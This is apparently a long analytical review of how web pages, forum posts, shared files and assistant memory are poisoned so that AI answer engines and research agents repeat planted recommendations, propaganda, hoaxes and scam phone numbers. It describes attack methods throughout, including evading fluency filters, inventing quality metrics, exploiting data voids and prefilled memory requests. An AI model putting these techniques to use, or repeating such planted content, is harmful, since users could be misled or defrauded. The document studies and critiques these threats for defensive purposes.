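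The planted recommendations had lower perplexity than ordinary Reddit posts because a language model had written them fluently. A standard filter, which removes high-perplexity text, would therefore remove real users' comments and keep the advertisements. Reversing the filter would help only a little. Across 300 planted and 300 ordinary snippets, the best of three methods would rank a random planted snippet as more fluent than a random ordinary one 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An attacker could also avoid a reversed filter by writing less fluently.

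Finally, to test whether poisoned reports looked different from clean ones, the team compared each poisoned report with a clean report on the same question and found similarities of 0.86 to 0.89. Clean reports on different questions within a topic were less alike, at 0.72 to 0.80. The team concluded that filtering reports for plausibility is ineffective.

The comparison does not really support that conclusion. Two reports on the same question should resemble each other more than reports on different questions, whether or not someone has poisoned one of them. A better baseline would be two clean reports on the same question, which would show how much the agent's writing varies without an attack. Similarity between whole reports is also a poor way to detect an attack that may add only one name to 500 words. The result does show that the rest of the report stays largely intact, so a reader would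 have little reason to be suspicious.

### Moderators and the live web

In the simulation, planted text stayed up indefinitely. On the real Reddit, a moderator might delete it within minutes, or the search engine might take days to index it. Zhang and colleagues measured neither delay. Reddit told 404 Media that it has been detecting and removing manipulated content for 20 years, and MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that the site removes nearly 2 million fake votes a day. Neither figure shows how long a single plausible recommendation would stay up.

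In a live-web test reported in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published articles containing invented terms and figures on nine sites open to the public, then questioned ten answer engines every day. Eight of the ten cited an article about an invented concept within a week. The team deleted all the articles after 11 days, but ByteDance's Doubao was still citing articles about that concept when the experiment ended four days later. Answer engines may therefore continue to use a post after moderators remove it.

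Liu and colleagues published whole new articles and did not use Reddit for this test. When they tried opening accounts on 22 sites, they found that Reddit required new users to build up a reputation score and had a high risk of deletion. Their articles about an invented concept had no competition, because nothing else on the web discussed it. Once an engine had begun citing the articles, their distinctive claims appeared in 32.2% of answers about the invented concept, but in only 3.5% of answers on a subject that people already discussed widely. Product recommendations and cancellation advice are also widely discussed, so the 32.2% figure is a poor guide to them.

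The Cornell team also chose topics that were likely to lead to user-generated pages and where manipulation could do harm. They state that the questions do not represent web searches in general. An attacker might therefore expect an exposure rate of 57% to 76% on a well-chosen topic while the text stays up.

### Would newer models repeat the name?

GPT-4o-mini, the generator in every attack, is a small model from 2024. Luo and colleagues ran their own research agent with three models from 2026: Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3. They built a collection of web pages about invented products, with a clear best product in each category, and added three pages claiming that the third-best product was the best overall.

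The agents read these promotional pages in every run and cited them in at least 99% of reports. But they never made the promoted product their top pick when the collection held 18 ordinary pages on the product category, and they picked it in only 6% of runs when there were six ordinary pages.

The other, subtler attack used three planted pages. One was an otherwise ordinary buying guide that introduced a made-up measure of quality and said most reviews overlook it, without mentioning the promoted product. The other two reported that the product scored far above its rivals on that measure. The product became the top pick in 16% of runs with 18 ordinary pages and 28% of runs with six. Success rates varied widely between models. With six ordinary pages, the attack succeeded in 47.5% of runs with Qwen3.8-Flash but only 7.5% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

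These results are not directly comparable with the Cornell ones. Making a product the top pick is much harder than getting it mentioned, and the promoted product was already a reasonable option that belonged in the report. An attacker with a fake customer-service number only needs to get it mentioned. Still, newer models can resist bare praise when other sources contradict it.

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) tested ten search agents and found that they became worse at recognising planted false evidence as it grew more plausible and more pages seemed to confirm it. Letting the agents search further made them less likely to end up with the false claim, but no better at recognising it. Prompts warning them to be careful led to more checking, but an agent that had already accepted a false claim rarely corrected it.

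## Measurements of what deployed answer engines cite and repeat

In December 2025, hours before Jake Paul boxed Anthony Joshua, Google's AI Overviews answered a search for the winner by naming Paul. The answer cited several pages, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, contained that claim. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) came across the error while comparing Google's search products in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*.

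Studies of real products usually measure only one of three rates: how often an engine cites pages that strangers can alter, how often it cites false pages, and how often it repeats a falsehood. An answer that cites a false Facebook post and repeats its claim counts towards all three, since almost anyone can post on Facebook. But the rates should be kept separate, because an engine may cite a Reddit thread that any stranger could have added to but that is accurate. It may also cite a false page in order to debunk it, or give a false answer that none of its citations supports.

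### Citations to pages that strangers can alter

Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, graded cited pages by their "content-injection barrier", or how hard it is to publish through a given source. They wrote 20 questions about each of nine Japanese and five American political parties, such as whether a party puts restraining government debt ahead of investing in growth. On 4 September 2025 they asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each of the 280 questions five times with web search on, which produced 4,200 answers.

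For Japanese political parties, the party's own website supplied 61% to 63% of each engine's citations. For American parties, it supplied 43.9% of OpenAI's citations, 28.1% of Claude's and 27.0% of Gemini's. Pages with a low barrier to publishing, such as Reddit threads, posts on X and personal blogs, made up 30.9% of Gemini's citations on American parties and 19.9% on Japanese ones.

The paper's introduction gives "approximately 30%" as the low-barrier share of citations in general, but the detailed results show that figure only for Gemini on American parties. For the same parties, OpenAI's other categories total 92.1%, which leaves at most 7.9% for low-barrier pages. The Cornell team likewise found many more user-written pages among Gemini's citations than among OpenAI's. Every question named a party, so the party's own site was an obvious place to look, whereas questions about products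 or hobbies have no such default source.

The team also measured how closely the answers followed each cited page:

reflection(c) = max sim(l, s)

Here l is any sentence of the answer, s is any sentence of the cited page c, and sim is the cosine similarity of their vectors. The researchers treated a score of 0.9 or more as close agreement and anything below 0.8 as weak. Low-barrier pages made up a larger share of the weak matches than of the close ones. This is only mildly reassuring, because an answer can repeat an invented product name from a page even if none of the answer's sentences closely resembles the page.

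In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions from real people about politics, health and the environment. The engines cited Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, more than any other site. The 25 most-cited sites received 23.8% of all citations, and Wikipedia received 15.2% of those, or about 3.6% of the total.

How dangerous that is depends partly on how long a false edit stays up, which none of these audits measured. It also depends on whether the engine reads the live article or a stored copy. If it fetches the live article for every question, an edit that lasts two hours can affect only the questions asked in those two hours. An engine that works from a stored copy might miss the edit entirely, or keep using it after an editor has removed it, much as Doubao kept citing the articles that Liu and colleagues had deleted.

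### How the sources differ from ordinary search results

People have always found false pages through search engines, so the useful comparison is between answer engines and ordinary search. Grossman and colleagues ran 14,212 queries through Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash, most of them on 7 and 8 December 2025. An AI Overview appeared for 51.5% of the queries in their most representative set of real searches. To compare the sources, they used the Jaccard similarity of two lists:

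J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The average overlap between AI Overviews and ordinary search results was 0.18, where overlap is the number of pages on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Each list had about nine pages, so they shared roughly three. AI Overviews and Gemini overlapped even less, at 0.11, although Google makes both.

The answer engines drew on obscure sites more than ordinary search did. The top-ranked source came from one of the web's 1,000 most popular sites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. But popularity is a poor guide to how easily a stranger can alter a page, since Reddit and YouTube are among the most popular sites.

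Gemini differs partly because of publishers' decisions. It never cited 21 well-known publishers, including Reuters, the BBC and the *New York Times*, that appeared repeatedly in the other two products. All 21 use the Google-Extended setting to keep their content out of Gemini. When reputable publishers withdraw, less reputable ones may take their place. But Facebook, Instagram and TikTok use the setting too, so it also keeps out a good deal of user-generated content.

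To check source credibility, the team asked what each member of the US Congress and each runner-up was known for. Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news sources, had rated about half of the sources retrieved. It gave medium or low credibility ratings to 15.0% of Gemini's sources, 11.4% of those in AI Overviews and 10.6% of those in ordinary search. The paper calls this concerning, but AI Overviews exceeded ordinary search by less than one percentage point, and a low rating describes a publisher's general record, not whether the retrieved page was false.

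The sources also changed when the researchers repeated a query. They measured this with rank-biased overlap, which gives extra weight to the top of a list and equals 1 for identical lists. Two simultaneous runs scored 0.86 in ordinary search, 0.69 in AI Overviews and 0.52 in Gemini. One user may therefore get an answer based on a bad page while another, asking the same question at the same time, does not. An audit that runs each query only once will miss some of these failures.

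### Machine-written and optimised pages

Allaham and Diakopoulos mainly wanted to know how many of the cited pages a language model had written. The four engines cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, classified about 16% of those as AI-generated.

The share was 27.8% of Copilot's sources, 14.7% of Gemini's, 9.4% of Perplexity's and 7.3% of ChatGPT's. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers divided by all the sources an engine cited, including pages their software could not read.

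Pangram's errors also suggest an undercount. It made no mistakes on 200 texts by people and 200 by models, but it missed 31.4% of 105 recent articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%, not 16%. This estimate assumes that models wrote all 105 articles, which the researchers could not confirm.

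The study did not check the facts on the model-written pages, and such pages are not necessarily false. Only 2.9% of them came from the 25 most-cited sites. The rest were spread over many other sites, most of which the engines cited once or twice, so blocking a few large sites would remove hardly any model-written pages.

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing web content so that answer engines retrieve, cite or recommend it. In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for such content and ran it on 10,095 pages that Google Search or Gemini had retrieved for 1,000 real queries. It flagged 8.90% of the pages (8.14% of those from Google Search and 9.09% of those from Gemini). Among pages with a last-modified date, the flagged share rose from 7.02% for 2024 to 12.80% for 2025 and 16.36% for 2026.

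When most pages are ordinary, even a fairly accurate detector can produce many false alarms:

share flagged = t · p + f · (1 − p)

In this formula, p is the true share of pages that are optimised, t is the share of optimised pages that the detector flags, and f is the share of ordinary pages that it flags. If t is 95% and f is 5%, a true share of 4.3% would produce the reported 8.9%, and more than half of the flagged pages would be ordinary.

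Those two rates are illustrative, but on the team's own test set, the false-alarm rates for human-written and AI-written ordinary pages differed by 10.8 percentage points even after training designed to close the gap. The higher rate, presumably the one for AI-written pages, must therefore be at least 10.8%. If AI-written pages do have the higher rate, some of the rise since 2024 may reflect the spread of AI writing rather than of optimisation. Chu and colleagues describe their results as estimates.

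They also examined 6,663 citations from the flagged pages to other pages and rated 69.34% as hard to verify, because the cited source had little editorial accountability or was difficult for a reader to inspect. The paper describes how an operator can exploit this by publishing a false claim on one site and citing it from another. The link works and the claim appears to have a source, but the operator wrote both pages.

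### Fake shops in shopping advice

Online shopping gives a more direct measure of harm, because a fake shop can take a customer's money. In September 2026 Podqi, an anti-counterfeiting company, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy the products of 151 brands, from Lululemon and Birkenstock to much smaller names. According to *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026), risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

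These figures count every mention, including warnings. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that about 9% of 6,795 answers mentioned a risky site. The chatbot recommended the site as a place to shop in 57% of those cases, listed it without comment in 34% and advised against it in 9%. Outright recommendations therefore appeared in about 5% of all answers. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its answers that included a risky site.

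"Risky" covered shops posing as a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned web addresses. An abandoned address can be used for fraud only after someone buys it, so that part of the count measures potential fraud. Questions about regional shops and international delivery produced risky addresses in 16% of answers. Some errors came from the chatbots themselves rather than from a bad source, as when they made up a regional site for a brand that had none. In one answer, Perplexity presented an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were genuine.

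Podqi sells protection against the problem it measured, so an independent repeat would be useful. It chose the questions itself, and the results do not measure how many real shoppers followed a bad link or lost money. The rate also fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing in the same month, so the ranking of the three products may not last long. Still, it makes sense that risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones, because small brands may have fewer genuine pages that can outrank an impostor.

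### The dispute over the Pravda network

An argument about Russian propaganda centres on the same question of whether good pages exist to compete with the bad ones. Pravda is a network of websites that present themselves as news outlets and republish pro-Kremlin claims. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, concluded that the network aims to influence chatbots more than to persuade readers directly. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and found that the chatbots repeated them in 33% of cases (Shumlianskyi, *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*, 2025).

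*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, reported a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Four copies of each chatbot answered in Manchester and four in Bern, giving 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. A Pravda site appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four (1%) used one to support a false claim.

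Citing the network and repeating its claims were largely separate failures. Gemini gave about two thirds of the 21 false answers, while Copilot produced nearly all the Pravda citations. Most of the answers that cited Pravda without endorsing its claim urged caution, but about a third of them presented its sites as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

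Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its scoring rules, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. But the choice of questions cannot explain the whole gap. Five of the 13 prompts came from NewsGuard's report and produced 160 answers. Even if all 21 false answers had come from those five, the rate would have been 13%, not 33%. The remaining gap could come from the scoring, from NewsGuard's other prompts, or from the smaller chatbots that only NewsGuard tested.

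The two sides also disagree about the cause. NewsGuard suspects grooming, which means flooding the web with falsehoods so that they enter a model's training data or the search results it uses. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, subjects on which few reliable pages exist. All 34 Pravda citations came from narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets had not covered, and none came from the three prompts about widely debunked claims. The researchers reason that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations on all kinds of questions.

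This is good evidence against a broad effect through training data, but much weaker evidence against manipulation through search. When someone invents a story, no reliable outlet has covered it yet, so for a while search can retrieve only the invented version. Liu and colleagues' made-up concepts likewise had no competing sources. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids deliberately. For search, the two explanations may therefore describe the same process and differ mostly in how large a role propagandists play.

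### Newer audits of state propaganda

The network has since grown. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, count nearly 300 active sites, which in 2025 published 6.3 million articles repeating 115 false claims. In late April 2026 these NewsGuard researchers tested the free version of Claude on ten pro-Kremlin claims. They asked about each claim neutrally, then as if it were true, and then in the role of a propagandist seeking help. Claude repeated the falsehood in 3 of the 20 answers to the first two kinds of question (15%), citing Russian state-affiliated media each time, and in 2 of the 10 answers to the propagandist prompts.

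One answer confirmed a made-up report that 450 Ukrainians die every month crossing the Tisza river to avoid the draft. It cited a Pravda site and an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT. The RT article contradicted the answer, giving a total of 45 deaths, which was accurate at the time.

NewsGuard describes the result as a sharp deterioration because Claude had cited Russian state-affiliated sources on 4% of similar prompts in seven earlier audits. But with 20 answers, the true rate of repeated falsehoods could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. Across all three kinds of prompt, Claude failed on 5 of 30 prompts in this audit and 3 of 45 in May 2025, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

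Chatbots did better in a larger test by NPR and NewsGuard in July 2026, which asked six popular chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that they debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion, so mixed answers counted as failures.

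The table sets these audits beside others by NewsGuard.

| Audit | Products | Claims tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025, from Shumlianskyi | 10 chatbots | 15 from the Pravda network | 33% repeated |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 chatbots | 13 prompts on Pravda claims | 5% repeated |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 chatbots | 10 in the news | Over 28% repeated |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | Claude | 10 pro-Kremlin, ordinary users | 15% repeated |
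| NPR, July 2026 | 6 chatbots | 15 from three states | About 25% not debunked |
| NewsGuard, July 2026 | 11 chatbots | 10 pro-China | 24% repeated in English, 33% in Mandarin |

The January figure comes from NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) and the last row from Lin and Blachez's *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (2026). The rows do not form a trend, because the claims, the products and the scoring all changed. With only ten or 15 claims, each one can greatly affect the result. In August 2025, for example, six of ten chatbots repeated one invented quotation from the speaker of Moldova's parliament, according to The Decoder.

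A chatbot can also fail to debunk a false claim without repeating it. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which leaves the user uninformed but does not spread the claim.

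The data-void explanation fits the difference between English and Mandarin, which Lin and Blachez attribute to the sources and systems available in each language. It also fits a working paper, described by NPR, in which AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. NPR also found state-aligned sources more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. Those sources may have caused the failures, or they may have been all Claude could find.

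The most useful part of NPR's test is its comparison with ordinary search, which shows what people would otherwise have read. The chatbots left a false story completely unchallenged less often than the search engines did. A search engine left a story unchallenged if the only relevant links on its first page repeated it. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories and Bing's failed to debunk most, though Bing produced a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions. The AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines listed them, so the chatbots' advantage seems to come more from how they used their sources than from which ones they found.

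Google objected that such questions are rare and do not represent normal use. The objection is partly fair, because all these rates describe what happens once someone has asked about a false story, and most people never will. To estimate how many users an engine misleads, researchers would also need to know what people ask. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots.

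## Reported incidents: planted pages, edited sources and shared company files

An incident report traces one wrong answer that somebody noticed back to its source. Such reports prove that real products fail in this way and often show how the false text got in. Unlike audits, which count the wrong answers to a list of questions, they give no error rate, because nobody counts the correct answers or the errors that went unnoticed. They also over-represent absurd errors, because almost anyone will question advice to put glue on pizza, while a scammer's phone number looks just like a real one.

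### Glue on pizza

Google opened AI Overviews to all its US users in May 2024. That month, an AI Overview recommended adding glue to pizza to stop the cheese sliding off, repeating an old Reddit joke. Another recommended eating at least one small rock a day and credited the advice to geologists at Berkeley, as the BBC journalist Thomas Germain recalls in the Scientific American podcast interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

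The rock advice began as a satirical article in *The Onion*. Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, explained in a company blog post at the end of the month that a maker of geological software had republished the article on its website. It looked like expert advice there, and the search had little else to find because hardly anyone has written seriously about how many rocks to eat.

Nobody wrote either joke to fool an AI system. The Daily Dot remarked that Reddit's users apparently did not need to try to fool it. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, discusses a similar unintended falsehood from Google as an AI hallucination, a term it uses for any plausible output that contains fabricated or inaccurate information. That definition also covers the glue answer, but there the model repeated a real comment, so checking the answer against its source would have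 found nothing wrong.

Reid wrote that Google had limited the use of satire and humour, restricted user-generated content in answers that might give misleading advice, and improved its detection of nonsensical questions. She also wrote that AI Overviews had breached Google's content policies on fewer than one in seven million of the queries where they appeared. That figure leaves out wrong answers that did not breach the policies. About a year and a half later, AI Overviews still took the winner of the Paul–Joshua boxing match from a satirical Facebook account.

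### An invented hot-dog champion

In February 2026 Germain tested how little effort it would take to plant a deliberate falsehood. Lily Ray, a search-optimization specialist, had told him that a post on one's own website was often enough. He wrote a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and put it on his personal site, which gets little traffic. He ranked himself first, for eating 7.5 hot dogs at a nonexistent South Dakota championship. He listed some real journalists, who had given permission, and some invented ones below himself.

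Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews, the Gemini app and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Gemini copied the page almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, though Gizmodo says it may have been slower to find the page.

Google's data showed no measurable public interest in the subject, so no other sources competed with Germain's page. The same was true of the concepts that Liu and colleagues invented and published.

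In a rival hoax, Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* published an article that put her at the top of a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain. Germain attributes this to the greater number of pages that mentioned his claim by then, including several blog posts and his own BBC article, which said that his contest was invented. If he is right, an article debunking his claim helped it beat hers, presumably by strengthening the link between his name and the subject. But this was a single attempt, and other causes are possible.

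The answers later changed. Gizmodo got an AI Overviews answer stating that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. The response to further questions mentioned a "misinformation case" but did not name Germain or link to his page. ChatGPT produced a hypothetical ranking of well-known technology reporters. After further questions, it described Germain's title as false and linked to the original post.

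It is not clear whether the companies fixed the weakness or only this answer, since by then there was plenty of press coverage that could correct it. Germain had also written a page about fictional traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. When the podcast's host searched for the subject during the interview, AI Overviews described two of the officers as real and gave their names and cities.

Germain also found companies that do the same thing for money. AI answers repeated a cannabis brand's claim that its gummies had no side effects. Answers about the best hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and the best firms for holding gold in a retirement account drew on press releases from companies they ranked highly. Companies often do this with blog posts that list the ten best products of some kind and put their own first.

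Such posts are much less persuasive in an ordinary list of search results. Someone who opens Germain's website and finds Germain at the top of the ranking has an obvious reason to doubt it. An AI answer repeats the ranking in the product's neutral wording, and readers have to follow a link to find out who wrote it, which Germain says few do.

### A rabies hoax that passed through a news site

Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai post falsehoods in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. The group started in January 2026 and had about 45,000 members by June. A favourite false story was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. One post added that Donald Trump had died on 7 June after Vance bit him. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) quotes the post, which gives Vance's age as 205 and says that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had recommended the bite, citing an article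 Kennedy supposedly wrote in red crayon on a restaurant colouring sheet.

A site called WKNA49 then published the story as news. Someone, or some program, had rewritten an obvious joke as a routine news report. The passage quoted in Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* omits the crayon and the colouring sheet, and bases Kennedy's advice on "literature Kennedy produced during his youth". The WKNA49 article attributes the account to unnamed sources.

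On 25 June the press reported that DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes answers above the search results, was telling users that Trump had died of rabies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist. It fixed the result and said it was planning updates. The article was dated 7 June, so the false answer could have been up for at most 18 days before reporters found it.

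Tom's Guide names Reddit as the answer's source, but neither of the cited pages was on Reddit, so blocking Reddit, as the Cornell team did in its test, would not have kept the story out. The hoax came from a site that anyone can write to and reached the generator through one that looked like a local broadcaster's. Most of the models Schuster and colleagues tested gave more weight to newspapers than to social media users, and a similar preference would have helped the hoax.

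The hoax fell into a data void because no newspaper had published an article saying that Trump did not have rabies, despite the heavy press coverage of American presidents. DuckDuckGo says that Search Assist answers always link to one or two sources, so a single false page can supply half or all of the cited evidence.

The choice of model may also have mattered. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, lists the outside models behind DuckDuckGo's AI features. Most are small and inexpensive, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5.4 nano. Nobody has shown that a larger model would have rejected the same two pages, although a report of a president's death from one unknown station ought to raise suspicion.

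Reddit took no action against r/poisonai. A spokesperson told AdNews that the group was clearly satire and so was not misleading under Reddit's rules. That is a fair judgement for people who visit the group and can read its boast of accurate, verified and trusted information. It does not hold for a system that retrieves one post on its own, or for readers of a website that has rewritten the post.

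Reddit says it has expanded its use of language models against ordinary spam, to look for coordinated fake behaviour. It reports that recent improvements block 23 million spam views a day, have caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments, and have cut users' exposure to spam by 20%. The figures don't show how many fake posts remain, and believable recommendations from accounts with normal histories are probably the hardest fakes to catch.

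### Companies and governments that write for chatbots

Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that r/poisonai does much the same thing as a brand that optimises its pages for AI answers. Their motives differ, and the Reddit group announces what it is doing, while a company that plants recommendations has good reason not to disclose it.

Moderators are often the first to notice planted posts. In the supplement communities that 404 Media reported on, they found companies posting recommendations meant for chatbots and changed how they moderate in response. Moderators can see suspicious posts and accounts, but not whether a chatbot has repeated the posts. The Cornell team's simulation with an invented compound addressed that gap.

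Some companies target an assistant's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations, rather than the web pages it retrieves. Microsoft (2026) reported numerous real attempts to do this against several assistants, with varying effectiveness, and calls the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning. A company publishes a link that opens an assistant with a prefilled request designed to influence which sources the assistant remembers and recommends. A planted memory could affect later conversations on other subjects, even if the assistant never retrieves the company's pages.

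Governments and political campaigns have also begun to publish in bulk for chatbots. *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute, an Israel-backed organisation presented as a think tank. In nine days it published 124 reports on Gaza, genocide and antisemitism, using technology built to get text cited by ChatGPT and similar tools. In October 2026 researchers described a network of fake local news sites covering political races in 14 US states. They concluded that its operators were writing for chatbots and the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, according to *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026).

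These two cases are good evidence of intent and effort but much weaker evidence of influence, since publishing 124 reports does not ensure that chatbots retrieve them. In Alyukov and colleagues' test, chatbots cited even the much larger Pravda network only on details that mainstream outlets had not covered. Local elections may have more of these gaps, because many small races get hardly any press coverage.

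### Fake support numbers

In September 2026 Israeli security researchers described a campaign, which they call Dark Sourcery, that plants false phone numbers for people who ask chatbots how to reach a company, such as an airline customer who wants to change a flight. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), a Russian-language report from Israel, scammers had published large numbers of posts, PDF files, reviews and fake support pages written to suit search engines and AI systems. ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews sometimes presented the scammers' phone numbers and links as a company's own.

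The person who answers such a call offers to change the ticket, then asks for card details or charges far more than the airline would. The scammers impersonated companies including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb, Chase and Wells Fargo. The researchers' software found attacks aimed at 374 brands, though chatbots did not necessarily give out false numbers for all of them. The count also does not measure how many customers lost money.

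Other security companies had reported the same trick. In December 2025 the firm Aurascape described scam support numbers in answers from Perplexity and AI Overviews, according to Gizmodo. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* found planted numbers for Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App, some of them aimed at people trying to report a fraud, whose hurry makes them more likely to hand over account details. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) describes a June test of four answer engines in which some recommended links led to live sites controlled by attackers. A year earlier, most bad links had led to unused web addresses that the models had made up.

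All of these firms sell security services, which gives them a reason to publicise the threat, but their reports give consistent accounts of how the scam works. It needs no technical skill beyond ordinary search optimisation. A phone number is also an unusually good target because a customer cannot tell whether it is correct by looking at it, and a model is unlikely to have memorised the correct one in training.

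The Israeli researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that such misinformation falls outside its vulnerability reporting programme. OpenAI closed the report because a model's answers vary, so the results could not be reproduced reliably. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) presents the responses as a denial of liability, but the replies described by NEWSru.co.il concern only what the companies accept as a security report.

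Google's reply makes some sense, because these programmes exist for defects in software and the scammers had not broken into anything. OpenAI's reason is less convincing, because one would expect this kind of attack to work only intermittently. Grossman and colleagues found that even two simultaneous runs of the same query often retrieve different sources. A scam number that appeared in only one answer out of 20 could still reach many people.

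### Google's spam rules now cover AI answers

Google had another channel for such complaints by then, having stated on 15 May 2026 that its spam policies apply to AI-generated responses in Search. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) calls the change a clarification, since the rules themselves stayed the same. The policy's definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate generative AI responses; it had not previously mentioned AI, according to Gizmodo's *Google's Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*.

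Google enforces the policy through automated systems and human reviewers, and a site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Several banned practices closely match the incidents, including producing pages in bulk to manipulate rankings, buying expired domains to exploit their standing, hiding text from human visitors, and publishing lists of phone numbers that add nothing of value. Dark Sourcery's fake support pages would probably break more than one of these rules.

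The policy is less suited to a stranger's post on a respected site. One rule forbids placing content on someone else's site mainly to exploit its ranking, but it exempts forums, comment sections and press-release services, which are legitimate places for outsiders to publish. Google also generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its domain. That is a sensible starting point for a newspaper, but on a large forum it could give a scammer's first post some of the credit other users have earned.

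Google can apply these rules only to its own search results. Its penalties may also come too late to stop a falsehood that takes effect within a day, as Germain's did.

### False articles that lasted ten years

Some false statements stay on Wikipedia for years before editors notice and remove them. From 2012 to 2022, a user called Zhemao wrote more than 200 articles about medieval Russian history for the Chinese edition and invented much of their content. The articles described wars, rulers and a great silver mine that never existed. They linked to one another and had detailed footnotes, so each seemed to confirm the rest.

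The Chinese novelist Yifan came across the silver mine in 2022 while looking for ideas for a book. In June that year, the news site Sixth Tone reported that Yifan had checked the references, consulted Russian speakers, and found that the cited books or pages did not support the story. Zhemao apologised and admitted having no relevant qualifications. Volunteer administrators blocked the user's accounts and deleted most of the articles.

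This case shows how long a poisoned document can remain in one of the web's most trusted open-edit sources. It came to light before ChatGPT existed and is not an example of an AI system repeating a falsehood. However, a retrieval system built on a copy of Chinese Wikipedia from those years would have held dozens of false articles that supported one another, on subjects where few other Chinese-language pages could contradict them.

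Most false edits last far less than ten years. Editors usually catch crude vandalism quickly, especially on popular pages. Zhemao succeeded by choosing a subject that few Chinese readers could check. An attacker who invents a product or a minor historical figure might likewise face far fewer watchful editors than one who changes the name of a well-known company's chief executive.

In August 2025, editors of the English Wikipedia adopted a rule that allows quick deletion of articles written by a language model and not reviewed by a person. This should help against bulk publishing, because a model can produce 200 footnoted articles in an afternoon. It helps less against careful falsehoods that a person has written or checked, such as Zhemao's.

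### Company assistants that read shared files

Company assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot search e-mail, chats and shared folders. Copilot retrieves only material that the employee asking the question has permission to open, but this does not protect against a dishonest colleague editing a document the employee can read.

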